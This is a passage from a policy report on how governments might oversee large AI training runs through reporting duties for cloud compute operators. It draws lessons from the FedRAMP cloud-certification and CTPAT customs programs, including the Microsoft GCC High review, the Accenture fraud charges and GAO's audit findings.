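| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | A critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation, for large developers only |
| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | Large frontier developers | A critical safety incident | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

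The AI Act calls the developer a "provider", which is easily confused with a compute provider. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the developer has two weeks to notify the Commission, starting when the model passes the threshold or when the developer learns that it will. A cluster of 100,000 H100s could reach the threshold in three days, so a developer that decided on such a run at the last minute could finish it before it had to notify the Commission. The Commission can also list models that nobody has reported.

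The European Commission can now enforce the EU duty. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that from August 2 the Commission could evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the EU's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information three weeks later. But a developer that trains a model in Texas and keeps it off the European market may have no obligations to the Commission.

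The California and New York laws use 10<sup>26</sup> operations mainly to decide which developers they cover. A covered developer must report certain incidents, most of which involve harm or a loss of control that has already happened, but it doesn't have to announce each new training run. In California, developers above a certain size must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, which gives officials some warning before a release.

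Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, also requires large developers to report the risks of their models (WGLT, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026) and undergo yearly independent audits (Edinger, *Illinois' Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*, 2026). An auditor could compare a developer's account of its training with its cloud bills, which would give officials some of the benefit of an operator's report.

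None of the duties still in force applies to a company that only rents out computing hardware. The dropped American rules covered an operator's own clusters and, under the customer-identification proposal, some training runs by its foreign customers. A reporting duty for trusted operators would therefore fill a gap, especially for American customers, whom that proposal left out.

### What the operator should report

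The simplest rule would make an operator report every customer whose compute use passes the threshold. The operator wouldn't have to judge the customer, and a report wouldn't imply wrongdoing. An inspector could check compliance against billing records, which raises *p*, the chance of punishment. With only a few dozen such customers, the government could read every report. But it would learn little about whether the training runs were dangerous, and much of the information would be about well-known companies whose training plans it could have guessed.

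A second design builds on Heim and colleagues' idea of withholding a large cluster until the developer has notified the government. The operator would also check that the developer had filed its own report. The developer would describe its data, safety tests and safeguards, which it knows far better than the operator does, and the operator would confirm that the stated size of the training run was plausible. If a developer declared 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations but reserved enough chips for five times as many, the operator would ask why and report an unsatisfactory answer to the government.

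Having developers file reports and operators check them makes better use of what each company knows, but it needs a rule that obliges developers to file. An operator in Frankfurt could ask to see the notice a customer sent to the European Commission, but an operator in Virginia would have no notice to ask for, because no American law now requires developers to report large runs. Operators could check only that a report existed and gave a believable size for the run, so a developer could still lie about its safety tests.

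The third possibility is to have operators report whatever looks suspicious, as banks do. Heim and colleagues favored something like this partly for privacy, since operators would send the government information only when they had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. It could also catch cases that a threshold misses, such as a biology start-up that won't explain its work or a customer that said it would use its chips to serve a model to the public but seems to be training one.

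A duty to report dangerous training runs could run into the same problem as bank reporting in the United States, where most reports apparently lead to no action. American banks generally have 30 days to report suspicious activity, and the law protects them from being sued over a report and forbids them to tell the customer. FinCEN received about 4.6 million of these reports in fiscal year 2023. When the Bank Policy Institute, an industry group, surveyed large banks in 2018, law enforcement had followed up a median of about 4% of their reports. The true rate of use is probably higher, because the group wants lighter rules and investigators may search old reports without contacting the bank.

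The economist Előd Takáts explained why in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011). If a bank faces a heavy fine for missing a criminal and almost no cost for reporting an innocent customer, it will report on very weak suspicion, and officials then struggle to find the useful reports among the rest. For a trusted operator the calculation would be roughly to report whenever

$$s \times (V + F) > k$$

where *s* is the chance that officials later decide it should have reported, *V* is the value of its status, *F* is the fine and *k* is the cost of reporting. If a report costs $1,000 and the operator stands to lose $10 million, it should report any case with more than a 0.01% chance of causing trouble. A valuable status would therefore make over-reporting worse.

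An operator may instead stay silent about its most important customers, even when it has quite strong evidence, because the cost *k* then includes the risk of losing a contract worth billions of dollars. A suspicion rule could easily leave officials with many reports about unfamiliar start-ups and very few about the largest developers. Keeping the reports secret, as is done with bank reports, would help, but a developer that received an official inquiry soon after a dispute with its cloud operator could probably guess the source.

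Egan and Heim would reduce the guesswork by having the government specify which profiles count as high-risk. A short list of observable triggers seems sensible, such as a missing filing, a false statement about size or a refusal to explain a large order. With so few big customers, even some over-reporting would be manageable. But the operator's main duty should be to check the developer's filing, or to report only size where there is no filing, because both are easier to inspect than an operator's suspicions.

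### Operators with a stake in the run

When Google reports the size of a training run at its own AI lab, it is reporting on itself. Requiring another department to check the filing doesn't help much, since both departments answer to the same executives. An operator that has only invested in the developer at least keeps records separate from the developer's.

Heim and colleagues suggest rules to keep operators and their customers sufficiently independent of each other, and antitrust limits on the partnerships where the incentive to collude is strongest. Either would take years and disrupt much of the industry. Requiring more outside evidence from operators with a stake in the developer would be quicker. An independent assessor could compare the reported run with chip purchase records, internal schedules and electricity use, and the government could inspect these operators more often.

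The power meter may be most useful here because it works even if the operator is untrustworthy. Kimpson and colleagues found that a suitable meter must take at least two readings a second. Ordinary electricity meters often record a figure only every 15 minutes, but a regulator could attach a faster one to an existing cable and protect it against tampering. It would be most useful at a site that the company had declared was only for inference. At a site where everyone expected training, it could confirm that training was happening but couldn't measure how capable the model was.

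Employees can also report dangerous training runs. California's SB 53 protects certain staff of frontier developers who report serious dangers. A technician at a separate cloud company might notice that a customer's declared use was false, but the law's own protections weren't written for that technician. Trusted status could require an operator to give its staff, including those who work for contractors, a confidential way to report concerns to the regulator.

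### Trade secrets

Even a report with only the date, location and number of operations of a training run can be valuable to a competitor. It may reveal that a new model is coming and roughly how much its developer is spending. Officials could leak the report or hackers could steal it, and a collection of reports on every frontier run would be an obvious target for foreign spies.

Existing rules offer some protection for confidential information. The Commission must respect trade secrets when it publishes its list of the most capable models, and California exempts incident reports from its public-records law. An agency could also accept run sizes in broad bands, since it doesn't need to know whether a run took 2.1 or 2.4 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The Commission already allows errors of up to 30% in developers' estimates.

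When the operator competes with the developer, checking the developer's filing could also reveal its plans. Anthropic, for example, would not want Google's staff to read a description of its next training run. The developer should send its report directly to the government and give the operator only a receipt with a reference number and the size range of the run. Google would learn little that it couldn't already work out from the number of chips Anthropic had ordered.

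## FedRAMP: certifying clouds for the US government

The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) created the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) in 2011 to approve the security of cloud services that federal agencies use. Approval gives providers access to federal customers, since agencies should use only approved services. Once one agency has accepted a service, others can rely on much of the same paperwork. In 2025, BIS required AI data centers to meet FedRAMP's High standard.

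### How a service gets approved

GAO's *Cloud Security* (2024), a report by the office that audits the government for Congress, describes a process that starts with the data a service will hold. The service needs a Low approval if a breach would do limited harm, a Moderate one if the harm would be serious, and a High one if it could be severe or catastrophic. In April 2023, about 76% of the approvals in use were Moderate and 17% were High.

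The level determines how many security controls the provider needs. FedRAMP picks them from the NIST catalog and, under the catalog's fifth revision, requires 156 controls at Low, 323 at Moderate and 410 at High. One control might require the provider to encrypt data in transit, and another to log who used each account. The provider explains in a security plan how it meets each control. It then hires a third-party assessment organization (3PAO) to test the controls and write a report, and lists the remaining weaknesses with dates for fixing them.

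An agency that wants the service reviews these documents and decides whether it can accept the remaining risk. If it can, it signs an authorization. FedRAMP's office, which is part of the General Services Administration (GSA), does a final review and lists the service in an online Marketplace. For most of the program's life, a provider could instead apply to a board of chief information officers from GSA and the Departments of Defense and Homeland Security. Officials at other agencies thought the board's reviews took longer but were more thorough.

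Other agencies can then reuse the documents instead of repeating the tests. The provider keeps sending the agencies vulnerability scans and progress reports on repairs, and an assessor retests a core set of controls at least once a year. If a provider falls short, FedRAMP can demand a corrective action plan, suspend the authorization or revoke it.

Most of this matches the six-step bargain described at the start. The exception is that the official who makes the main decision, by signing the FedRAMP authorization, usually works for an agency that is waiting to use the service, whereas a BIS official has no use for a data center in Johor.

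### Cost and take-up

GAO asked 13 providers what authorization had cost them, and eight gave estimates, ranging from $300,000 to $3.7 million. The estimates are hard to compare because they cover different expenses. One provider's $367,000 covered only its assessor, while a small company's $3 million also covered staff, contractors and changes to its systems. In most cases, sponsoring a service cost an agency between $69,000 and $400,000. These sums would be small for the owner of an AI data center, since $3.7 million buys only about 120 H100s at $30,000 each.

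FedRAMP authorization is a noticeable burden for smaller cloud companies. In the survey for GAO's *Cloud Computing Security* (2019), 36 of 47 providers said the resources they needed were a major or moderate challenge. For GAO's 2024 report, four providers said they had struggled to find a sponsor because agencies wanted their services but did not want to do the work of authorizing them.

The program has still grown quickly. The 24 largest agencies used 390 authorizations in June 2017, 926 in July 2019 and 1,478 in April 2023, counting each agency's use of a service separately. By then FedRAMP had authorized 300 services, and another 92 were going through the process.

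Agencies also kept using services that FedRAMP had not authorized, although OMB had required them to use the program since June 2014. In the 2019 survey, 15 of the 24 agencies admitted doing so, and one of them used 90 such services. Nine agencies reported it in early fiscal year 2023, including GSA, which runs the program. Some agencies had needs that no authorized service met. An official at another agency said that authorization was too expensive for providers without much federal business. GAO partly blamed OMB for not monitoring whether agencies complied.

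This reduces *V*, the value of the status in the compliance formula, because a provider that can sell to agencies without an authorization has less reason to get one and less to fear from losing it. In this case the government's own agencies undermined the incentive, not the companies.

### The 2022 law and the 20x redesign

FedRAMP was based on White House policy until December 2022, when Congress wrote it into law. The FedRAMP Authorization Act replaced the old board with a new one and required GSA to automate security reviews. It also required agencies to presume that an existing FedRAMP assessment is adequate, which gave them more reason to reuse it. The act expires after five years unless Congress renews it.

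The act required OMB to issue new guidance, which it did in July 2024. OMB wanted FedRAMP to have enough expertise to check providers' security claims itself, according to ProPublica, an investigative newsroom that studied the program's internal records. The Trump administration then cut FedRAMP's staff and budget. By March 2026 the program had about two dozen employees and an annual budget of $10 million, its lowest in a decade. GSA told ProPublica that the program's role was "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough" but to give agencies enough information to decide.

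Many agencies are poorly equipped to decide. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2026) examined eight cloud systems at four agencies and found that the agencies fully monitored only three. The Department of Veterans Affairs could not show that it collected activity logs for either of its systems. The Small Business Administration promised auditors a signed security plan for one system but never sent it. Eight systems are too few to represent the whole government, but a 2023 audit of four other agencies found similar gaps.

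In March 2025, GSA announced FedRAMP 20x, a redesign meant to make reviews faster and less expensive. Under 20x, a provider's systems continuously produce security data that software can check, which should replace many of the long documents. GSA hopes to cut the time to authorization by up to half. A first pilot produced 12 authorizations at the Low level by September 2025. That month, FedRAMP (2025) announced that it had cleared the backlog under the old process and reduced its own final review to less than 30 days. The government shutdown that autumn delayed 20x's remaining phases by about three months, according to FedRAMP's *The Work Continues* (2025).

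FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026), published in June, introduced a single set of rules for 20x and the older process, which it calls Rev5 after the fifth revision of the NIST catalog. FedRAMP will accept no new Rev5 certifications after June 11, 2027, and existing ones will last until at least the end of 2028. According to a preview of the rules in FedRAMP's *Changelog* (2026), Classes A to D replace the labels based on impact levels, and providers can seek certification directly from FedRAMP as well as through an agency, which should help companies that can't find a sponsor. The High level is the part of 20x most relevant to AI data centers, but it is the least tested because it comes last in the timetable in GAO's 2026 report, with pilots due to finish by March 2027.

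Automation should make some breaches easier to catch. In 2019 GAO found that providers were sending their monitoring reports as copy-protected PDFs and spreadsheets, which agency staff had to open and read one at a time. Software can spot an unencrypted disk much faster. But the provider's own systems produce the data and cover only what the provider has connected to them, so they would miss an undeclared team of engineers, for example.

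### Assessors and their clients

A third-party assessor (3PAO) needs FedRAMP's accreditation, but the cloud provider chooses the assessor and pays its fee. One provider told GAO it was hard to find an assessor that fit its priorities and budget, which suggests that providers compare assessors before choosing one.

FedRAMP knew about this conflict of interest and tried to work around it. ProPublica reports that the program encouraged assessors to tell its reviewers in confidence about problems they were unwilling to raise with their clients or put in an official report. A former reviewer said two firms hired by Microsoft, Coalfire and Kratos, did so in 2020. Both reportedly said they could not get the information they needed to assess GCC High, Microsoft's cloud for sensitive government work.

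Kratos "absolutely refutes" that it would approve a product it could not fully vet, and says it doesn't regard its talks with FedRAMP as a back channel. Coalfire did not answer ProPublica's questions. Microsoft said it knew of no back channel and had always cooperated with its assessors. GSA says the arrangement creates no inherent conflict for auditors who meet professional standards, and that an assessor with doubts should record them as a formal finding.

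If the former reviewer is right, the assessors noticed the problem, and their dependence on the client affected only what they wrote down. FedRAMP received the private warning, but an agency deciding whether to buy GCC High would have read the official assessment, which recommended it. FedRAMP later placed Kratos on a corrective action plan because it wanted the firm to push Microsoft harder. Such a plan can end in loss of accreditation. Kratos disagreed with the decision but gave some of its assessors more training.

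### The Accenture charges

Even an assessor with no conflict of interest has to rely on what the provider's staff show it. In December 2025 a federal grand jury indicted a former senior manager at a government contractor on charges of misleading agencies about a cloud platform that the US Army and others used. The charging documents do not name the contractor, but Washington Technology's *US charges former Accenture employee with misleading feds on cloud platform’s security* (2025) identifies it as Accenture Federal Services.

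According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Senior Manager for Government Contractor Charged in Cybersecurity Fraud Scheme* (2025), the manager claimed the platform met the FedRAMP High standard, despite repeated warnings that it lacked required access controls, logging and monitoring. Prosecutors allege that she hid these gaps from third-party assessors in 2020 and 2021 and told colleagues to hide the system's true state during demonstrations. Wilson Sonsini's *DOJ Indicts Former Senior Manager of Federal Contractor over Alleged Misrepresentations* (2026) notes that the contractor's cloud customers also included the Departments of State and Veterans Affairs.

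She faces two counts of wire fraud, one of major government fraud and two of obstructing a federal audit, and has pleaded not guilty. The case appears not to have reached a verdict by early December 2026. Prosecutors have not charged Accenture, which told SecurityWeek that it had reported the matter to the government itself and was cooperating (*Former Accenture Employee Charged Over Cybersecurity Fraud*).

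If the allegations are true, assessors tested the platform two years in a row without discovering that it lacked basic logging and access controls. The government found out because the company came forward, and the indictment followed four years after the alleged fraud ended. That doesn't suggest a high *p*, the chance that the government detects and punishes a breach.

The compliance formula treats a company as a single decision-maker, but the company's employees do the work and can go to prison, in this case for up to 20 years on each wire fraud count. That risk may lead a manager to refuse to sign a false statement even if it would be profitable for her employer. The law firm Hogan Lovells sees the charges as a sign that prosecutors are newly willing to pursue individuals.

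The False Claims Act lets the government recover up to three times its losses from contractors that lie to get paid. The Justice Department has used the act against poor cybersecurity since 2021, and Hogan Lovells counts several corporate settlements in 2025. In one that involved FedRAMP, the defense contractor MORSECORP agreed in March 2025 to pay $4.6 million over several security failings. One failing was that it kept its email with an outside cloud company without making sure that the company met standards equivalent to FedRAMP Moderate. Because MORSECORP was the cloud company's customer, the settlement gives contractors a reason to choose a secure cloud but does little to deter cloud providers from exaggerating their own security.

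### Microsoft's government cloud

Microsoft's GCC High provides Office programs such as email and Teams to agencies and defense contractors that handle sensitive data. In early 2020 the Justice Department authorized and began using it, and in April the application reached FedRAMP for what should have been a final check. Officials expected little trouble because an assessor and a large department had already reviewed the product against the same standard.

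FedRAMP's reviewers asked Microsoft for diagrams showing where data was encrypted as it moved between servers. They told ProPublica that Amazon and Google routinely supplied this. Microsoft said the request was too difficult, so the reviewers suggested starting with email alone. Months later they received a paper on encryption strategy that left out where data was encrypted and decrypted. The exchanges continued like this for three years, and one reviewer said they "never got past Exchange", Microsoft's email service.

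In October 2023, after 480 hours of review and 18 technical meetings, FedRAMP's interim director ended the process and told Microsoft it would have to start again if it still wanted authorization. Microsoft enlisted the Justice Department's help. At a meeting that December, the department's chief information officer, who had approved GCC High in 2020, sat beside Microsoft's representative and criticized FedRAMP's work.

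A new director restarted the review in 2024 with a new team. The team got through only two of the many services in GCC High, but that was enough to find fundamental problems with how Microsoft found and fixed vulnerabilities. It reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". FedRAMP authorized GCC High anyway on December 26, 2024, with conditions, and warned agencies about unknown risks in a cover report. It did so because, according to the team's summary, a refusal "would impact multiple agencies that are already using GCC-H".

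Microsoft says it gave FedRAMP comprehensive documentation and never received the 2024 team's criticisms. Its representative blamed the lack of a standard for the diagrams, which he said left the company guessing what the reviewers wanted. He may have a point, since an applicant can't easily meet a requirement that has no fixed form. But FedRAMP did send Microsoft a template, and Microsoft's competitors apparently met the requirement. Microsoft also says it has met the conditions of the authorization. GSA did not answer questions about GCC High, but said FedRAMP had strengthened its governance since 2020.

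Both times, the reviewers identified what they couldn't verify, and the first team stopped the process. The weak part of *p* here was punishment, not detection, because FedRAMP's rules let agencies use GCC High during the review. By the time FedRAMP wanted to refuse authorization, the Justice and Energy Departments and much of the defense industry relied on the product. Each year of delay increased the pressure on FedRAMP to stop asking for the diagrams, when it should have increased the pressure on Microsoft to produce them.

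Some of the people involved also moved between the government and Microsoft. The company's representative was a former Army official. The Justice Department's chief information officer joined Microsoft in 2025. The former deputy attorney general who had launched the campaign against contractors with poor cybersecurity also joined that year, after leaving office in January. Microsoft says that both hires followed all ethics rules and that hiring the chief information officer had "absolutely no connection" with the decisions on GCC High. ProPublica does not show otherwise. Job offers aren't needed to explain the Justice Department's behavior, because it had already moved its work onto the product, and the official who approved it would have had to answer for a serious breach.

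### Engineers in China

In July 2025 ProPublica revealed that engineers in China were helping Microsoft maintain the Defense Department's computer systems. The engineers gave instructions to Americans with security clearances, known as "digital escorts", who carried them out on the systems. The escorts often knew much less about the technology than the people they were supervising. A former Microsoft engineer told ProPublica that if a script with a harmless name did something malicious, an escort would have no idea. A former Microsoft vice president who had helped develop the arrangement replied that other safeguards, such as logs of all activity, could reveal a problem.

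Microsoft called its program "tightly monitored" but soon stopped using engineers in China for this work. ProPublica reported in August that the Pentagon had sent the company a letter of concern about a "breach of trust" and opened an investigation. In September, after the practice had gone on for nearly a decade, the Pentagon banned vendors from using staff in China on its systems and required records of maintenance by other foreign engineers, according to ProPublica.

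The arrangement had survived so long partly because of what Microsoft left out of its paperwork. A 2025 security plan obtained by ProPublica did not mention foreign engineers or operations in China, although Microsoft maintained that it had told the government about them. The company had also used such engineers on GCC High, despite a Justice Department rule that barred non-citizens from maintaining the department's systems without a waiver. Microsoft acknowledges that the GCC High plan it gave the department did not mention the engineers either, but says it told officials about them before 2020. A Justice Department employee said his colleagues learned about them from the press.

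An assessor who works from a security plan is unlikely to test what the plan leaves out. This matters for model weights because maintenance staff can reach the machines that hold them. An operator could have excellent encryption and well-guarded doors, and officials could still not know who repairs its servers. Requiring operators to state the nationality and employer of everyone with administrative access, with a penalty for false answers, would be more useful than a general duty to describe the system.

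### Suspension and revocation

It is unclear how often FedRAMP has suspended or revoked an authorization. GCC High shows why it would hesitate to revoke a large provider's authorization. Revocation would first hurt the agencies using the service, which would have to move their data and retrain their staff, or keep using a service their own government had declared unfit. A small provider with one federal customer is much easier to remove than one whose software runs a whole department's email. More important providers are therefore probably less likely to lose the status, although a breach at one of them would do the most damage.

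FedRAMP has milder measures than revocation, such as the conditions and cover report it attached to GCC High's authorization. These are better than nothing, but a warning has little effect on customers who have already bought the service. Revocation might not end a provider's federal sales either, because many agencies have used services that lacked authorization.

Officials would face the same difficulty with trusted status for compute providers, because Microsoft, Amazon and Google also run much of the government's information technology. But withholding export approvals would not shut down any department's computers, so officials could more credibly threaten to withhold chips than government contracts.

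### What the common standard achieved

In GAO's 2019 survey, 11 agencies said that FedRAMP had made their data more secure, and ten said that security had stayed the same. One thought its data had become less secure because moving to the cloud had reduced its control over the data. These answers are weak evidence in the program's favor, because agencies don't measure security very precisely.

The providers' complaints are better evidence. Eight of the companies in GAO's 2024 report said that meeting the requirements had been expensive and slow, often because they had built their services for commercial customers and had to re-engineer them. Two had to change how they encrypted data. Companies rarely pay to rebuild systems that already meet a standard, so FedRAMP must have changed some of their services.

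The case for sharing reviews is also strong. Of the 23 agencies that answered, 22 found third-party assessments useful, and 21 said that relying on the old board's authorizations reduced their costs. With 1,478 uses of 300 services, the average service had about five agency customers. If each service needed one full review, agencies avoided roughly 1,178 repeats. At $69,000 to $400,000 each, those repeats would have cost about $80 million to $470 million. The real saving must be smaller, because an agency that reuses a package still has to read it, and some agencies would never have bought a service they had to review themselves.

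However, the Chinese hackers who read the Commerce Secretary's email in 2023 did so through GCC, a cheaper Microsoft cloud that FedRAMP had authorized. One breach doesn't prove that the standard is useless, since the older systems that agencies ran themselves were often worse. Comparing breaches at authorized and unauthorized services would provide better evidence than any survey. On the evidence available, FedRAMP has probably raised the minimum standard and clearly spared agencies some work, but it has been much less successful at refusing suppliers that the government already needs.

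### What a certificate covers

FedRAMP certifies the controls of a particular service, within a boundary the provider defines, rather than the company as a whole. Microsoft's authorization for GCC High, for example, does not extend to the rest of its cloud. Most authorizations cover finished software such as email or billing programs. Of the 1,478 in use in April 2023, only 255 included infrastructure, the basic computing power that an AI developer would rent.

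The controls are meant to protect the government's data. They cover the provider's staff, machines and software, and the accounts of the people who use the service. They don't require the provider to find out who owns a commercial customer elsewhere in its cloud, or what that customer is training. A provider could meet every requirement of a High authorization for its government service while renting 50,000 H100s in another building to a shell company that refused to explain what they were for.

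## CTPAT: lighter customs checks for certified traders

The Customs Trade Partnership Against Terrorism (CTPAT) rewards certified traders with less frequent cargo examinations, whereas FedRAMP approval brings a cloud company customers but still subjects it to yearly audits. U.S. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) created CTPAT in November 2001, two months after the September 11 attacks. Officials feared that terrorists would hide a weapon in a shipping container, but they couldn't open every container without disrupting trade. If CBP could identify companies with good security, it could spend more time on the others.

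CTPAT had almost 11,000 participants by August 2025, according to GAO's *Supply Chain Security* (2026). Importers made up 30% of them, and the rest included trucking companies, foreign manufacturers and customs brokers, who file importers' paperwork. Participants brought in over 51% of US imports by value in fiscal year 2023.

### From application to the top tier

An importer applies online and sends CBP a description of its security. GAO's *Supply Chain Security* (2008) describes the review that follows. A CBP specialist compares the description with the minimum criteria for the importer's type of business, normally within 90 days, and CBP checks the importer's record of customs violations. If both are satisfactory, CBP certifies the importer at the lowest of three tiers, and its benefits begin.

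Most of the criteria concern procedures. A company must have written rules for sealing containers, screen the people it hires, test the security of its computer networks, and start its own investigation as soon as it learns of an incident. Some are more demanding. For high-risk sea routes, for example, a shipping line must have outsiders audit its vessels' security at least five times a year.

A CBP specialist then visits the company to check whether its practices match what it wrote. CBP calls this validation, and by law it should happen within a year of certification "to the extent practicable". An importer may have to show the specialist its foreign suppliers' sites as well as its own. In 2008 a visit took between 4 and 12 hours. CBP must repeat the validation at least every four years, and it now does some of these visits virtually.

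| Tier | What the company has shown | What an importer may gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1, certified | An acceptable written description and customs record | A slightly lower risk score |
| 2, validated | Security that met the minimum criteria when CBP visited | A lower score, fewer examinations, and priority when CBP does search its cargo |
| 3, exceeding | Security beyond the minimum criteria | Still fewer examinations, faster release of cargo at every threat level, and joint exercises with CBP |

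The risk score comes from CBP's Automated Targeting System, software that applies hundreds of rules to the data on each arriving shipment. CBP must examine every shipment that the software rates as high-risk. Tier 1 status can lower a shipment's score by up to 20% of the high-risk threshold. If the threshold were 100 points, a shipment that scored 115 could drop to 95 and avoid the mandatory examination, even though CBP had not yet visited the importer. Officers can still choose to open any shipment.

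Members can also use faster lanes at the Canadian and Mexican borders and unload ships sooner at some seaports. In 2008 CBP had tiers only for importers, because it couldn't think of anything more to offer the other members. Those companies gained mainly by winning or keeping customers, since importers preferred certified truckers and some required their suppliers to join. Compute providers might benefit in the same way if AI developers or their insurers preferred approved data centers, which would make the status more valuable at no cost to the government.

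### What GAO found between 2005 and 2017

At first, companies received the benefits as soon as they applied, before CBP had read their security descriptions. GAO's *Cargo Security* (2005) reports that CBP ended this practice in February 2004 but still gave benefits before visiting the companies. By November 2004, it had certified about 4,200 companies and validated 409 (about 10%). CBP had planned to visit every member within three years of certification, but gave up that goal as membership grew from about 1,700 companies in January 2003 to more than 7,000 in November 2004. In August 2004, it had only 40 specialists to make the visits.

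The visits were also weak. The specialist and the company agreed beforehand which measures to check and which sites to see, and the specialist checked only a few measures. CBP had no minimum standard for a validation. It discouraged specialists from using a set checklist because it didn't want to appear to be conducting an audit.

CBP replied that CTPAT was a voluntary partnership, not a test of compliance with regulations, and that it was one of several layers of protection. GAO answered that the other layers may work less well if CBP checks members less without knowing whether their security is reliable. GAO's answer seems right, because even though companies join voluntarily, the public bears the risk when CBP inspects their containers less.

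By 2008, Congress had written CTPAT into law and CBP had fixed many of these problems. The agency had issued minimum criteria for nine of the ten kinds of member and made importers wait for a visit before receiving the larger benefits. It had 156 specialists and had validated 79% of certified members. But GAO still found that CBP couldn't be sure members met the criteria.

One reason was the software specialists used to record their visits. It filled in "no" by default, so a reader couldn't tell whether a company had failed a check or the specialist had skipped the question. CBP also thought it impractical to test members' security directly, yet it didn't require specialists to use the results of companies' own audits instead. When a specialist recommended improvements, CBP had no systematic way to find out whether the company had made them. China, where many American importers have suppliers,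 did not let CBP's staff in to conduct validations.

The next review, GAO's *Supply Chain Security* (2017), found that CBP had collected faulty data since 2012 on how often it examined and held shipments, so CBP couldn't show that members were getting the lighter treatment it had advertised. A software update in August 2015 had also changed some members' certification dates, so staff had to work out by hand who was due for a visit. CBP had corrected both problems to GAO's satisfaction by March 2019.

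Industry officials still spoke well of the program, and companies kept joining, presumably because they believed it helped them. But a company can't weigh the cost of new fences and background checks against a benefit that nobody has measured. A government could more easily prove the value of a fast lane for AI chips, because both sides can count the licences an operator no longer needs and the weeks it saves.

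### The 2026 review

For its latest report, GAO compared CBP's database of seizures with a log of incidents involving CTPAT members, both for fiscal years 2020 to 2024. The database gave the total number of security incidents in the cargo supply chain, including smuggled drugs, weapons and counterfeit goods. CTPAT's headquarters staff keep the log, mostly by searching the database each day. GAO also analyzed CTPAT's records of suspensions and removals, and read the files of five randomly chosen members that had been involved in incidents.

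The seizure database held about 215,000 incidents. About 2,200 of them, or 1%, involved CTPAT members. About 4% of the membership, or 480 members, had incidents; 320 had one and 160 had more than one. Almost half of members' incidents were drug cases.

GAO considered these figures reliable enough as approximations but thought they might be too low. The log leaves out incidents that members report themselves or that field offices discover, and nobody at CBP could say how many there were. In the log, 39% of entries didn't describe what officers had seized. Some incidents may also appear twice, because staff make a separate entry for each member involved.

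CBP's guidance requires an investigation, called a post-incident analysis, of every incident involving a member. Staff carried out 35 in five years, covering less than 2% of the incidents. Officials told GAO that the guidance was out of date and that they investigate only when the program's leaders ask them to, after seeking more information from the member involved.

CBP's records show that it suspended or removed 166 of the 480 members, or 35%. The true number is probably lower, because 30 of those records appear to be duplicates, and without them the total would be about 136, or 28%. About 60% of the records were also missing at least one piece of information, and GAO concluded that the data weren't reliable enough to answer its questions about enforcement. Even the lower total is almost four times the number of formal investigations. Unless some investigations covered several members,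 CBP must have suspended or removed many companies without the analysis meant to establish who was to blame.

CBP also took a long time to act against some members. In September 2021, officers seized prescription medication in an incident involving a CTPAT air carrier. Staff noted that they would not investigate, gave no reason, and let the carrier keep its status. The carrier was involved in 37 more incidents before CBP suspended it in October 2023, and in three more during the suspension. CBP reinstated it in April 2024. Another incident occurred the same day, and by the end of September there had been 76 since the reinstatement. GAO found no record of further action against the carrier that fiscal year.

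An airline carries freight for thousands of shippers and may not have known about any of these packages. Part of the 2024 increase may come from a change in what CBP logged. But either explanation would have been easy to write in the file. This carrier was one of only five members in the sample, so such cases are probably not very rare.

CTPAT had 157 staff in July 2025, or about one for every 70 members. CBP has to complete roughly 2,750 validations a year to revalidate every member every four years. It had not planned for the work of handling incidents, partly because officials don't expect members to be involved in any. It also had not published a strategic plan for the program since 2004, although the law requires one. CBP's parent department, the Department of Homeland Security, accepted all six of GAO's recommendations, including one for written criteria for suspending members.

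### Does 1% of incidents show that members are safer?

CT Strategies, a consultancy, took the 1% figure as support for the program's aim of letting CBP treat members as lower-risk. That figure is a share of incidents by count, so it is not directly comparable with members' 51% share of imports, which is measured by value. Express parcels accounted for 81% of all incidents, and one container of electronics can be worth as much as hundreds of parcels. Members may therefore send far less than half of all shipments by number.

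CBP also finds much of its contraband by examining cargo, and it examines members' cargo less. Suppose that members and non-members smuggle equally often per shipment, and that an examination is equally likely to uncover contraband from either. Members' share of the incidents that CBP discovers would then be

$$\frac{s \times e}{s \times e + (1 - s)}$$

where *s* is members' share of all shipments and *e* is how often CBP examines their shipments compared with everyone else's. If members send 5% of shipments and CBP examines them a fifth as often, the result is about 1%. The figure that GAO found could thus arise even if members were no more honest than anyone else.

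If members send half of all shipments, however, the same gap in examination rates would make their share of examinations about 17%. To bring that share down to 1%, CBP would have to examine members' cargo about a hundred times less often than other cargo, which is hard to believe. The answer depends on two numbers that GAO doesn't report. CBP should be able to supply them, since in 2017 it gave GAO preliminary examination rates by type of transport and membership tier.

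The log also seems to be incomplete before fiscal year 2024. The number of logged incidents involving members roughly quadrupled between fiscal years 2023 and 2024, which CBP officials said was because staff had begun to record small trademark violations and seizures of the chemicals used to make fentanyl. Counterfeit goods are the most common kind of incident overall, with about 76,500 cases in the four years before 2024. The CTPAT log listed two intellectual property cases in those four years and 374 in 2024, when members' share of all incidents rose to a little over 2%. The 1% average therefore includes four years in which staff apparently left out most counterfeiting cases involving members.

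Excluding express parcels also changes the results. The table uses GAO's figures to compare all incidents recorded for each kind of carrier with those that involved a CTPAT carrier of the same kind.

| Carrier | All incidents, 2020–2024 | Incidents involving CTPAT carriers | Share | Share in 2024 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air | 21,636 | 888 | 4% | 5% |
| Sea | 10,696 | 654 | 6% | 18% |
| Commercial truck | 4,475 | 310 | 7% | 11% |
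| Rail | 323 | 208 | 64% | 69% |

These percentages are rough because incidents are counted differently in the two records. For example, the CTPAT log includes some cases of people crossing the border illegally, which the seizure database omits unless officers also seized something. The rail figure may only mean that most rail freight travels with CTPAT members. Still, the shares are all well above 1%, though nobody can say whether they are high or low without knowing how much cargo members carry by each route.

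Being involved in an incident doesn't make a company guilty, and customs brokers, who handle documents rather than cargo, were the largest group among the 480. CBP also vets applicants' customs records, so members may well be more law-abiding than average. But that would reflect CBP's choice of honest companies and wouldn't show that the program had made anyone's cargo more secure. To show an improvement, CBP would have to compare companies before and after they joined.

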